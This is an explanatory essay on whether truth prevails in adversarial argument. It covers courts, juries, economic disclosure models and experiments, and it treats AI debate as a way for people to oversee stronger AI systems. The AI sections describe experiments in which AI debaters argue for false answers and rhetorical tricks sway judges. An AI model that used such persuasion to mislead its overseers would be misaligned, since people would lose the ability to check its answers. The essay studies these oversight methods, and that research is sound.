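# Does truth win adversarial argument? Evidence from courts, juries and fact-checking

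## What it means for truth to win an argument, and how it can be measured

In adversarial argument, two parties each make the best case they can for opposing answers to a question, and someone outside the dispute decides between them. Trials in common-law countries such as England and the United States work this way, and so do competitive debates. Since 2018, some AI researchers have also proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The person deciding usually knows less about the matter than the parties, so the method relies on the hope that the party with the truth on its side tends to win anyway.

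### The claim in law and in AI

Lord Eldon, an early nineteenth-century Lord Chancellor, held that "truth is best discovered by powerful statements on both sides of the question". In *Does The Adversarial System Serve Us Well?*, the barrister Thomas (2023) takes the quotation from a 1957 judgment of Lord Denning. In *Herring v. New York* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court said that American criminal justice rests on the same idea, that "partisan advocacy on both sides of a case" is the best way to convict the guilty and free the innocent. A New York statute let judges sitting without a jury refuse to hear closing arguments, and the trial judge had refused to hear the defence lawyer's before convicting the defendant. The Supreme Court held the statute unconstitutional. It reasoned that some judges will have misread a case by the time the evidence closes, that a closing argument may correct them,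 and that no judge can tell beforehand which cases those are. This reasoning implies that the same judge will decide some cases differently, and better, after hearing the argument.

In adversarial procedure, the opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and a neutral person or panel decides. In inquisitorial procedure, a judge or another official directs the search for evidence and the questioning. The fact-finder is whoever decides what happened, whether a judge, a jury, a volunteer in an experiment or an AI model. A lay judge is a fact-finder without expertise in the disputed matter. Real systems mix the two procedures, so comparing courts across countries is a poor test of whether adversarial argument finds the truth. For example, investigating judges now oversee only a small minority of French criminal investigations, as Thomas notes, while English coroners' inquests are formally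 inquisitorial but often become contests between lawyers.

Weigend (2003), in *Is the Criminal Process About Truth?*, argued that the adversarial theory rests on three assumptions: each side holds part of the truth, each wants it to come out, and each has an equal chance to convince the fact-finder. He thought all three were often false in criminal cases. The prosecution may be entirely right, a guilty defendant wants the facts hidden, and a poor defendant depends on an overworked public defender. But the theory may not need the second assumption. If a false story is harder to defend against an opponent than a true one, even a party who cares only about winning does better with the truth.

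*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases its proposal on that condition. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human then picks one winner, and the other agent loses. The paper's central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In its example, the agents debate where someone should go on holiday. One recommends Alaska, and the other counters with Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At any of these steps, the human may wrongly think the matter is settled. But the human only has to follow the one point still in dispute, not everything else that bears on the choice, such as the beaches and the weather. A liar has to defend the weakest part of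 the story, because a good opponent will attack it there.

Irving and colleagues say that experiments must determine whether the claim holds in a given setting. They also require that any evidence the debaters reveal be impossible to fake. A debate about whether a coin landed heads is not useful if nobody ever shows the coin. Their game differs from a trial because neither agent has to defend a falsehood, both may give the same answer, and one refuted point can be enough to lose.

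In most later experiments, AI debate has been closer to a courtroom trial. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, one of them false, and a human or a weaker model picks the winner. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual comparison, consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions, but no opponent speaks. The experimenters assign the expert the true answer half the time, so the judge learns nothing just from knowing which answer the expert supports.

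### Four quantities

"Truth wins" can refer to any of four numbers. *Baseline accuracy* is how often the fact-finder is right without hearing the arguments. *Accuracy after argument* is how often they are right after hearing both sides. The *gain over hearing one side* is accuracy after argument minus accuracy after hearing only one advocate. The *truth advantage* is how much more often an advocate wins when arguing the true side than when arguing the false side, with skill held equal.

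Suppose there are 100 disputes, each with two possible answers, one of them right, and a judge who must choose. The figures are invented.

| What the judge hears | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 60 |
| One advocate, who argues the true side in 50 disputes and the false side in 50 | 65 (45 of the first 50, 20 of the second) |
| Both advocates, equally skilled | 75 |

Baseline accuracy is 60%. Accuracy after argument is 75%, which is 10 points higher than after hearing only one side. The truth advantage is measured by running the same 100 disputes again with the advocates' sides swapped. Across both runs, each advocate wins 75 times with the true answer and 25 times with the false one, so the truth advantage is 50 points.

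The 75 appears twice because the true side's win rate is the same as the judge's accuracy. Every dispute has exactly one true side, and the judge is right exactly when that side wins. Someone who reports that truth beat falsehood three times in four has therefore reported only the judge's accuracy. If A is that accuracy as a fraction, the truth advantage between equal advocates is A − (1 − A), or 2A − 1, which is 0.5 when A is 0.75.

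Suppose a second judge knows the field and is right in 85 disputes out of 100, both before and after hearing the advocates. Truth wins 85% of the time, and the truth advantage is 70 points, well above the first judge's 50. If a lone advocate can talk this judge down to 80, hearing both sides also produces a gain of 5 points over hearing one. Only the baseline, the judge's score before hearing any arguments, shows that the debate made no difference.

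Real experiments produce the same pattern. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recorded judges' beliefs before and after each debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The accuracy of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4, judging debates on the same set of topics, fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Truth won far more often when the model was the judge, but only the human judges became more accurate after hearing the debate.

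A baseline also helps explain the difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the accuracy of people judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Nearly two points of the final ten-point gap were there from the start. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points, and consultancy lowered it by a little over one.

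Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that when the lone expert argues for the wrong answer half the time, debate may do better only because the judge always hears both sides, rather than hearing just the wrong side in half the cases. *Confirmation bias* (2025) discusses a harder comparison, double consultancy, in which the judge hears an advocate for each answer but the advocates never respond to each other. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy must come from the exchange itself.

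Open consultancy, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend, can make the judge right more often without making the judge any better at catching falsehoods. Suppose the lone advocate in the invented example now picks the true answer in 90 of the 100 disputes. The judge still believes a truthful advocate 90% of the time and an untruthful one 60% of the time, and so is right in 85 disputes (81 and 4), ten more than after hearing both sides. The total rises only because the advocate defends fewer falsehoods. For this reason, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues score an arrangement by comparing the probability that the judge assigns to an agent's answer when the agent argues for the truth with the probability when the same agent argues for the falsehood. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, about 0.29, regardless of how often the agent would choose to lie.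 For identical debaters who speak simultaneously, the score reduces to a measure of the judge's accuracy, which restates the equality above.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, nonetheless prefer open consultancy, because making an expert defend an answer it would not endorse artificially weakens the baseline. Their judges approve or reject one proposed answer. Raw accuracy is also misleading here, because a judge who approves everything scores 70% if 70 of 100 proposals are correct. The paper therefore reports a score that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and on incorrect proposals.

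Measurements of truth's advantage also need to account for differences in the debaters' skill. An advocate much more skilled than her opponent might win 95% of disputes when she argues for the true answer and 70% when she argues for the false one. Truth then has a 25-point advantage, but it still loses 70% of the disputes in which she argues against it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) accounted for skill by having each pair of AI debaters swap sides, which also cancels out the effect of some answers being easier to defend. They gave each debater one rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing incorrect ones, and used the difference as the measure of truth's advantage. To measure the judge's accuracy, they matched each model against a copy of itself.

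### Trials without an answer key

Measuring any of the four quantities requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer, known independently of the verdict. Courts hardly ever have it, because people hide their crimes and those who know most about a crime often have the most to lose by telling. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) remark in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* that courts would not make false convictions if anyone had a systematic way to check whether a conviction was accurate.

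*Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) distinguishes two senses in which a verdict can be correct, one procedural and one omniscient. If a guilty person is tried on weak evidence, acquittal is procedurally correct because the prosecution has not proved its case, but conviction is correct in the omniscient sense because an observer with perfect information would convict. The claim that truth wins arguments concerns the omniscient sense, since a court can follow its rules faultlessly and still let the false side win.

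Researchers therefore use substitutes, the cleanest of which is a laboratory task whose answer the experimenter knows. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon or padding. Sometimes that side accused the culprit, and sometimes it accused an innocent suspect. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward the side with the device. Because either side could have the device, the design separates influence on the judge from correctness, which is impossible with court records. The size of the effect is less certain, since the experimenters kept only debates in which the device had already swayed at least one AI judge.

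Laboratory experiments can measure all four quantities, but only under simplified conditions. The stakes are lower than in court, the experimenter usually decides who will lie, and the advocates seldom have to find their own evidence. The baseline is also hard to control. Michael and colleagues used questions about fictional stories that the judges had not read, and in 91% of debates the judges began close to even odds. But when Khan and colleagues drew questions from the same collection, people who saw only the question and the two answers picked the right one 60% of the time.

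Agreement between independent deciders can be measured in real trials. In two large American studies, judges recorded how they would have decided criminal cases being tried by juries. Excluding hung juries, judge and jury agreed in 80% of cases in the 1950s and 77% in 2000–2001. Spencer estimates that chance alone would produce 62% agreement in the later study. Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues call the two agreement rates essentially the same in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*.

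Inferring accuracy from agreement requires an assumption. If two deciders are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.82 whether p is 0.9 or 0.1, because two deciders who are nearly always wrong agree just as often as two who are nearly always right. Common sense rules out the lower value for courts as a whole. Shared error is a more serious problem. A convincing but mistaken witness can mislead both judge and jury, and their agreement then makes both look more accurate than they are. More elaborate models, which infer a hidden "true" category from the pattern of verdicts, have the same problem. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) examines how they can overstate deciders' accuracy. Judge and jury have also heard the same arguments, so their agreement is evidence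 about their accuracy after argument, but not before it.

Exonerations come closest to revealing the truth in actual cases. The National Registry of Exonerations, in its *April 2025 newsletter*, counted 147 in the United States in 2024, with an average of 13.5 years lost to imprisonment. *European exonerations* (2026) describes 144 European cases. These cases prove that courts convict innocent people, and their files show what evidence the fact-finder believed. But the proof of innocence varies in strength. DNA cleared the convicted person in only 20 of the 91 European cases in which a crime had actually occurred, and *Confessions and Denials When Guilty and Innocent* cautions that the American registry lacks a clear external criterion of innocence for some of its cases.

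Exonerations also reveal only wrongful convictions, since nobody keeps a register of guilty people whom juries acquit. And they depend on someone reopening the case. Appeals in the United States mostly concern procedural mistakes, according to *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse*, so an exoneration usually requires something unusual, such as compelling new evidence. Gross and colleagues found that the chance of exoneration drops sharply once a court moves a prisoner from death row to a life sentence. Resentencing doesn't change whether the prisoner is guilty, so the drop reflects a less intense search for errors once the threat of execution is gone. A count of exonerations therefore partly reflects how hard people looked, and a low count in some class of cases is weak evidence that its verdicts were right.

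## Why opposed interests might bring out the facts: the formal models

Weigend's objection was that a guilty defendant wants the facts hidden. To study whether a court can reach the truth anyway, economists model a trial as a game in which each party chooses what to show the judge. The game is in equilibrium when no party could gain by changing only its own choice. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, used this method to examine the conventional view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that it does so only under certain conditions.

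### Documents that nobody can forge

Suppose a contractor's mistake burns down a warehouse, and a judge must set the damages. (The figures in this and later examples are invented.) A stock list shows that the fire destroyed goods worth $60,000. A repair bill adds $25,000. A receipt shows that the owner later sold the scorched remains for $15,000, so the right award is $70,000. Both parties have copies of all three documents and can withhold any of them, but can't forge one. The judge is naive, meaning that she calculates the award from the documents she sees and never considers what might be missing.

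The owner shows the stock list and the repair bill, which brings the award to $85,000. The contractor then produces the receipt, which lowers it to $70,000. Any document still missing would move the award up or down, so one of the two always has a reason to show it. Neither party cares about the truth, and the judge doesn't need to be good at spotting concealment. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) summarise this result in *Nothing But the Truth?*, writing that an unsophisticated decision maker will make a fully informed decision if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

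A shrewd judge may not need the second party. Suppose the only evidence is a valuation that the owner holds, and the loss is equally likely to be $10,000, $20,000 and so on up to $100,000. If the judge awarded the average, $55,000, to every owner who stayed silent, owners who had lost $60,000 or more would show their valuations. Silence would then mean a loss of $50,000 or less, with an average of $30,000, so owners who had lost $40,000 or $50,000 would also show theirs. The same reasoning repeats until only owners who lost $10,000 have nothing to gain by showing their valuations. A judge who reasons this way learns the loss in every case. A naive judge keeps awarding silent owners $55,000, which is more than any of them lost. An opponent with a copy of the valuation can prevent that mistake by showing it to her.

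In these examples the evidence already exists. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) instead lets the parties decide which investigations to commission. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and convicts if that probability reaches 50%. A prosecutor working alone could order a test that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 such defendants, it flags 30 guilty and 30 innocent. A flagged defendant is therefore 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge, reasoning correctly, convicts all 60. A defence lawyer with the same choice of tests would order one that separates the guilty from the innocent, and only the 30 guilty defendants would be convicted.

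Ravindran and Cui prove that when one party's gain is the other's loss, competition between them typically reveals everything in every equilibrium. Either party could order a test that settles the matter, so neither will accept an outcome worse for it than the truth. Because their interests are opposed, this also means that neither can do better than the truth. The tests in this model are free, and the judge sees both which tests the parties chose and the results. The parties also need a reasonable choice of tests. If they have very few, adding an opponent can leave the judge with less information, but a single imperfect test can be enough if each party may repeat it as often as it likes.

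Disclosure by opposed parties, then, brings a naive judge to the truth when:

- nobody can forge evidence or pass off a bare claim as evidence;
- each party can get hold of the evidence that would help it;
- whatever hurts one party helps the other;
- showing evidence costs little compared with what it would gain;
- the judge understands the evidence once she sees it.

The parties' interests may not be fully opposed. If the owner had paid the contractor in cash and both had hidden the payment from the tax authorities, neither would mention it, even if it was highly relevant to the damages. Theorists have studied the other conditions more, because courts often fail to meet them.

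### Claims that nobody can check

Without the documents, the judge has only the parties' word. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make and that the listener cannot check. The owner wants the largest possible award and the contractor the smallest, whether the loss was $10,000 or $100,000, and both can make the same statements in either case. Because their incentives and options don't depend on the truth, the average award doesn't either, and the judge would do as well to decide without hearing them.

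Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel began this line of work in 1982 with a model of one expert advising one listener. In their model, cheap talk conveys information if the expert's interests are close enough to the listener's, but the advice gets vaguer as those interests diverge. Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins (1998) concluded from this that listeners who cannot tell whether a speaker shares their interests should ignore the speaker unless something outside the conversation, such as a penalty for lying or a threat of verification, makes false statements risky.

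In a laboratory experiment by Boudreau and McCubbins, two people see the correct answer to a maths problem with two options, "a" and "b". One benefits if the listeners get it right and the other if they get it wrong, but the listeners don't know which is which. If the first person states the right answer, the second does best by stating the wrong one. The listeners then hear one "a" and one "b" whichever answer is correct, so in theory they should have to solve the problem themselves. The actual listeners did better than they would have alone.

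Some models give more reason for hope. The thesis *Strategic Communication Games* shows that advice from two experts can fully reveal the truth when their biases point in opposite directions. In these models, each expert usually wants the answer pushed a certain distance from the truth, so each still cares what the truth is, unlike a plaintiff who always wants more money.

The difference between checkable and uncheckable statements explains why Irving and colleagues insisted that AI debaters must be unable to fake evidence. AI debate falls between the two cases because the judge can check small steps of an argument but not the whole argument. The complexity-theory results about debate start from that assumption.

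### Evidence that only one side may have

The naive judge in the warehouse case was safe because both parties had every document. Often, though, one side has much better access to the facts, and the judge doesn't know what it has found. Kim (2016) points out in *Adversarial Bias, Litigation, and the Daubert Test* that full revelation in the Milgrom and Roberts model depends on the informed party always having the information. If a party may have found nothing, the judge can't tell whether its silence means that it has no evidence or that it is hiding some.

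Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, showed that a judge can learn a good deal even when neither side produces evidence. Suppose an owner blames a contractor for a fire, and a security recording is equally likely to clear the contractor or to show that he caused it. The contractor obtains the recording 80% of the time and the owner 40%, and each shows it only if it helps. In 200 such disputes, the recording clears the contractor in 100, and he produces it in 80 of those. It incriminates him in the other 100, and the owner produces it in 40. In the remaining 80 disputes nobody produces the recording, and the contractor is to blame in 60 of them. The judge should therefore rule against the contractor when neither side produces it.

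| What the judge does when nobody produces the recording | Right decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Rules against the contractor, who is better informed | 180 |
| Tosses a coin | 160 |
| Rules against the owner, who is less well informed | 140 |

A neutral investigator who found the recording 60% of the time, the average of the two parties' chances, and guessed the rest of the time would also be right in 160. The example is a simple case of Shin's finding that the adversarial procedure is strictly superior even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because it lets the arbitrator put the burden of proof where it does most good. Shin (1996), in an earlier version under the same title, traced the advantage to increasing returns to a party's information. In the example, raising the contractor's chance of finding the recording from 80% to 90% adds 10 right decisions,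 while raising the owner's from 40% to 50% adds none.

The judge would be right in 180 disputes even if the owner had no chance of finding the recording, so almost all the gain in this example comes from her reasoning about silence rather than from the clash of two opponents. That gain depends on the judge knowing who is better informed. If she gets that backwards, she does worse than the neutral investigator. Civil courts ordinarily put the burden of proof on whoever sues, which here would be the owner. People also don't seem to reason this way unprompted. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000), the experimental subjects did not draw the inferences that Shin's model requires.

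Kim adds that a party with the burden of proof may as well hire an honest expert witness. That party loses unless its expert produces favourable evidence, and by assumption no expert can invent good results. An expert who hides bad results doesn't help, because the party also loses if its expert stays silent.

### Evidence that the parties select

Most disputes involve many pieces of evidence, and each side presents the ones that help its case. *Naive, Biased, yet Bayesian* (1996), by Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi, shows that this need not mislead a jury, even one that assumes the evidence it sees is a fair sample.

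Suppose a buyer claims that a large shipment of fruit arrived spoiled, and 70% of the crates are in fact spoiled. The jury will award $100,000 times the share of spoiled crates among those it sees. Opening a crate costs either side $100. The buyer shows only spoiled crates, and the seller shows only sound ones. The buyer has to open about 1.4 crates to find one worth showing, at a cost of $143, while the seller has to open 3.3, at a cost of $333. Each side keeps opening crates until one more exhibit would cost as much as it would gain. By then the buyer has shown 147 spoiled crates and the seller 63 sound ones. The jury sees 210 crates, 70% of them spoiled, so it gets the right answer even if it doesn't know how the crates were selected.

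The result holds for any true share, because favourable evidence costs less to find for the side that has more of it. But it depends on both sides paying the same price per crate. If the buyer could open crates for $50, the jury would see 82% spoiled. The result also depends on the jury weighing many small items. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that relies on the single most favourable piece of evidence from each side with a neutral investigator who averages a sample. The parties have better information, and the investigator has no bias. The paper finds that neither system is always better.

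Parties can also agree on all the evidence but disagree about what it means. For example, two economists may use the same sales figures to predict different prices after a merger. In the model in *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016), each party proposes an interpretation, and the court judges it by how likely it makes the evidence. If the court can always tell which interpretation makes the evidence more likely, both parties propose the best one, because any exaggeration would lose to a slightly smaller exaggeration.

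Real courts make mistakes, so the paper gives the plaintiff a probability of winning equal to

L_P^λ / (L_P^λ + L_D^λ),

where L_P and L_D are the likelihoods of the two interpretations and λ measures how well the court can tell them apart. Suppose the plaintiff's interpretation is four times as likely. At λ = 0 the court tosses a coin, at λ = 1 the plaintiff wins 80% of the time, and at λ = 2 he wins 94% of the time. As λ grows without limit, he always wins.

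When the court can err, both sides have a reason to exaggerate, because a more extreme interpretation wins less often but brings a better award when it wins. They usually exaggerate by different amounts, so the errors don't cancel. Froeb and colleagues find that the average award is biased toward the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. The bias shrinks as the court gets better at comparing interpretations and as evidence accumulates. The better interpretation can therefore win most of the time while the average award is still biased toward the other side, and counting wins would not reveal that bias.

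### What the contest costs

With λ = 1, that formula is the economist Gordon Tullock's model of a contest, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Tullock criticized adversarial trials, and the fruit case shows why. The buyer and the seller each opened 210 crates, so together they spent $42,000 arguing over $100,000. A neutral inspector could have opened 100 crates at random for $10,000 and come within about nine percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. Emons and Fluet (2011), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, describe the complaint as needless duplication and too much misleading information.

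Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost, contrary to models in which it costs more. But they worry that the parties' own wealth limits what they can spend, so the level of justice may be inefficient and large inequalities can follow.

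Emons and Fluet start with documents that nobody can forge, as Milgrom and Roberts do, but make them costly to present. Suppose the judge expects a loss of $50,000, both parties know the true figure, and presenting the evidence costs $2,000. The owner presents the evidence only if the loss exceeds $52,000, and the contractor only if it is below $48,000. In between, both stay silent and the judge awards $50,000. The error is never more than $2,000, so a small cost of disclosure reduces accuracy only slightly.

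In the next version of the model, the parties can exaggerate, but doing so costs them money. Testimony costs γ + κ(claim − truth)², where γ is the fixed cost of presenting a case and κ sets how fast the cost rises with the size of the exaggeration. If κ is set so that exaggerating by $10,000 adds $5,000 to the cost, an owner who lost $70,000 claims about $79,000. The judge expects this, corrects for it and awards $70,000. The owner has wasted money on an exaggeration that didn't mislead the judge, but he can't safely claim the true amount, because the judge would take a claim of $70,000 as a sign of a smaller loss.

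If the judge orders one party to testify, that party exaggerates by $10,000 whatever the true loss. If she orders both to testify, she gives each claim half the weight, and each party exaggerates by only $5,000. Since the cost of lying rises with the square of the lie, the two smaller lies cost $2,500 in all, half as much as the single large one. Hearing both sides therefore helps even if neither exposes the other's lies, but only when the judge requires both to testify. When the parties decide for themselves, the model predicts that they never both testify, which is hard to reconcile with ordinary trials.

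Emons and Fluet then add up the costs of testimony and of wrong awards. Letting the parties decide whether to testify works best when accuracy matters moderately. A judge who controls the testimony does better when accuracy matters very little, because she can refuse to hear anyone, or very much, because she can require testimony. When lying is a large part of the cost and the judge starts out very uncertain, she does better by controlling the testimony, however much accuracy matters. These results assume that the judge knows exactly how much people exaggerate.

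### Two partisans or one neutral investigator

Two opposing sides may duplicate each other's work, but someone has to be willing to search for the facts. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued that two partisans can be cheaper to motivate than one neutral investigator.

Suppose evidence may exist for the owner and, separately, for the contractor. Each search takes effort worth $2,400 and succeeds 40% of the time. Nobody can observe the effort, and pay can depend only on what the judge decides. If evidence turns up for only one side, that side wins. If it turns up for both or for neither, the judge leaves things as they are.

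One investigator could do both searches for a bonus, paid if the judge finds for either side. The chance of one-sided evidence, and so of a bonus, is 40% after one search and 48% after both. The second search adds only 8 percentage points because it often turns up something that cancels the first. The bonus therefore has to be $30,000 to make the second search worth $2,400 of effort, which brings the expected pay to $14,400. If each search succeeded half the time, the second would add nothing to the chance of a bonus, and no bonus would persuade the investigator to do it.

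Now one advocate is hired for each side, and each is paid only if she wins. An advocate who searches wins if she finds something and her opponent doesn't, which happens 24% of the time. If she doesn't search, she never wins. A bonus of $10,000 is enough to get her to search, and the expected pay for the two together is $4,800.

The argument assumes that the employer pays for decisions. If the employer could pay for each piece of evidence instead, $6,000 apiece would be enough to motivate a neutral investigator. The argument is also more about effort than honesty, since an advocate who finds evidence that harms her side will hide it if she can. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition* (Kim, 2014) likewise finds that advocates exert more effort, but which system is more accurate still depends on the circumstances.

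### What would test the models

The models' predictions differ mainly because their assumptions about evidence and judges differ. An experiment that tests one of the models has to reproduce its assumptions. For example, a finding that volunteers learn from unchecked claims is relevant to the cheap-talk prediction but not to Milgrom and Roberts's model.

| Model | Main assumptions | Prediction | What would count as a test |
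|---|---|---|---|
| Milgrom and Roberts | Both sides hold the same unforgeable evidence and have opposed interests | Even a naive judge reaches the truth | Give both sides the same documents and see whether the damaging ones come out |
| Crawford and Sobel; Lupia and McCubbins | Claims are free and nobody can check them | Opposed speakers teach the listener nothing | Compare listeners with people who hear no claims, then add a penalty for lying |
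| Shin | Either side may lack the evidence, and the judge knows who is better informed | Silence counts against the better-informed side, and the judge beats an equally informed investigator | Vary each side's access to the evidence and look at verdicts when nobody produces any |
| Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) | Both sides pay the same to search and show only what helps them | A naive jury gets the right answer on average | Let two sides sample from a known mixture, then make searching cheaper for one |
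| Froeb and colleagues | Everyone sees the evidence, but the court errs in comparing interpretations | Awards lean toward the more extreme and less likely interpretation | Fix the evidence, vary its quantity and measure the bias in awards |
| Emons and Fluet | Both sides know the truth, testimony is costly and lies cost more as they grow | Small disputes end in silence, and each side exaggerates less when the judge orders both to testify | Compare the size of lies when one side testifies and when both must |
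| Dewatripont and Tirole | Effort is invisible and pay depends on the decision | Two advocates gather more evidence for the same money | Pay advocates and neutral investigators by outcome and count what they find |

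## Experiments that compare ways of finding facts

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and their colleagues began to compare adversarial and inquisitorial procedure in laboratory experiments. According to Crombag's *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (2003), they concluded that adversarial procedure is better at establishing the facts of a case and at combating bias, and that people prefer it whichever system their own country uses. The experiments support the claim about preference much better than the claim about facts.

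### One speaker or two

Their experiment on bias, published in 1972, concerned a tavern brawl in which one man had used force against an attacker. College students acting as judges decided whether this was lawful self-defence. They heard 50 short statements of fact, 25 favouring the defendant and 25 damaging to him. In the adversarial version, two students sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", and each read out the 25 statements that helped their side. In the inquisitorial version, one person read all 50, still grouped by side. Half the judges had first heard about a series of similar cases, most of them involving unlawful conduct, so that they would expect this defendant to be guilty too.

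Judges who expected guilt convicted significantly more often after hearing one speaker than after hearing two. Among judges without that expectation, the number of speakers made no significant difference.

*Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (Damaska, 1975) argued that this experiment had nothing to do with finding the truth. The evidence was evenly balanced and the case had no correct answer, so the judges who followed their bias may have been right. The judges also did not have to decide whether any of the 50 statements was true. They took the facts as given and applied a legal standard to them. This is closer to hearing closing arguments than to hearing evidence, and continental courts also hear closing arguments from both sides.

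His main objection was that the judges sat silent in both versions. In a continental trial, the judge reads a file on the case beforehand and then questions the witnesses herself. An experiment that leaves this out can't show how well such a trial works.

Even the finding about bias may have little to do with argument. The difference between the two procedures was largest partway through, when the judges who expected guilt had heard only the damaging statements. Nobody had yet answered those statements under either procedure, but the procedures differed in whether the speaker was openly a prosecutor. Diamond and Zeisel, in *Book Review*, a 1977 assessment of the book that collected these experiments, suggest that judges discount statements from a known partisan and are less critical of someone who seems balanced. Discounting would protect a defendant from a misleading prosecutor, but it would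 also make judges too slow to believe an accurate one.

Damaska proposed a better test. Experimenters would film a staged crime, such as a killing by a drunken driver, and list every fact that a viewer could observe. Witnesses would watch the film. Some judges would then question the witnesses themselves, while others listened to lawyers examine and cross-examine witnesses the lawyers had prepared. Each judge would submit a list of findings, and the experimenters would score it against the film. They could also plant a lying witness to see how much the lies damaged the findings under each procedure.

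### Buying the evidence

Lawyers also decide how hard to look for evidence, and Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied this with 104 first-year law students. Each student acted as a lawyer in a case much like the tavern brawl and had five chances to buy facts from the experimenter. Each fact cost more points than the last, and students believed that the points they saved would add to their pay. Half were "client-centred", with pay that depended partly on winning. The others were "court-centred" and were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on who won. The experimenters also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought were favourable.

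Client-centred students bought significantly more facts than court-centred students only when 25% of what they found was favourable. Between 18 and 20 different facts reached the judge, whether a pair consisted of two partisans, two neutral lawyers or one of each. This goes against the usual argument that partisans find more facts, and against Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction that two advocates produce more evidence when they are paid to win.

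Court-centred students gave the judge nearly the same mixture of facts that they had found, while client-centred students held back almost everything that hurt their client.

| Who presented the evidence | Evidence found | Evidence the judge received |
|---|---|---|
| Two court-centred lawyers | 25–75 | 25–75 |
| Two client-centred lawyers | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two client-centred lawyers | 25–75 | about 36–64 |
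| One client-centred lawyer, one court-centred | 50–50 | 60–40 in favour of the client |
| One client-centred lawyer, one court-centred | 25–75 against the client | about 33–67 |

The number of facts that each side bought explains the shift to 36–64. Client-centred students with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average, and a quarter of them, about 7, were favourable. Their opponents bought 17, and three-quarters of them, about 13, were favourable. If each side shows only what helps it, the judge sees 7 facts against 13, or roughly 35–65. If both sides had bought the same number, she would have seen the original 25–75. In Froeb and Kobayashi's model, both sides stop searching at the point that leaves the jury with the true proportion. These students didn't, because the one with the weaker case kept searching.

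Lind and colleagues point out that the weaker side's extra search can be useful, because the first facts found may be unrepresentative and the search partly corrects for that. But if the first facts are representative, the extra search makes a strong case look weaker than it is. The experiment can't show which happens more often, because it measured the balance of the evidence and not whether anyone reached the right answer.

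It also isn't clear that real lawyers would search this way. The students had one case each, but Diamond and Zeisel note that a public defender with too many cases may instead neglect the unpromising ones and work on those she can win.

The client-centred students presented a slightly less one-sided selection of facts when they faced another client-centred lawyer than when they faced a court-centred one. Lind and colleagues thought the more competitive students had mistaken some damaging facts for helpful ones. Diamond and Zeisel's explanation is closer to the disclosure models. They suggest that a lawyer who expects the other side to reveal a damaging fact may prefer to reveal it first. Defence lawyers often ask their own clients about their criminal records for this reason.

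### What people prefer

Studies of which procedure people prefer had more consistent results. In one study, students took part in a hypothetical case of business espionage. Some believed they were guilty, some believed they were innocent, and others didn't know. Both the participants and the people watching favoured the adversarial trial. College students in the United States, England, France and Germany preferred it when they could choose among several procedures. Students who did not yet know which side of a dispute they would be on also preferred it, which suggests that they weren't just choosing whatever would help them win.

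Preferences matter for designing courts. *Procedure*, by LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, argues that a democracy can identify acceptable procedures only by considering how participants perceive them. But a litigant's liking for a procedure, or belief that it found the truth, is poor evidence that it did. *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) found that the outcome of a dispute strongly affected people's views of how much truth and justice the adversarial system produces, but did not affect their views of the inquisitorial system.

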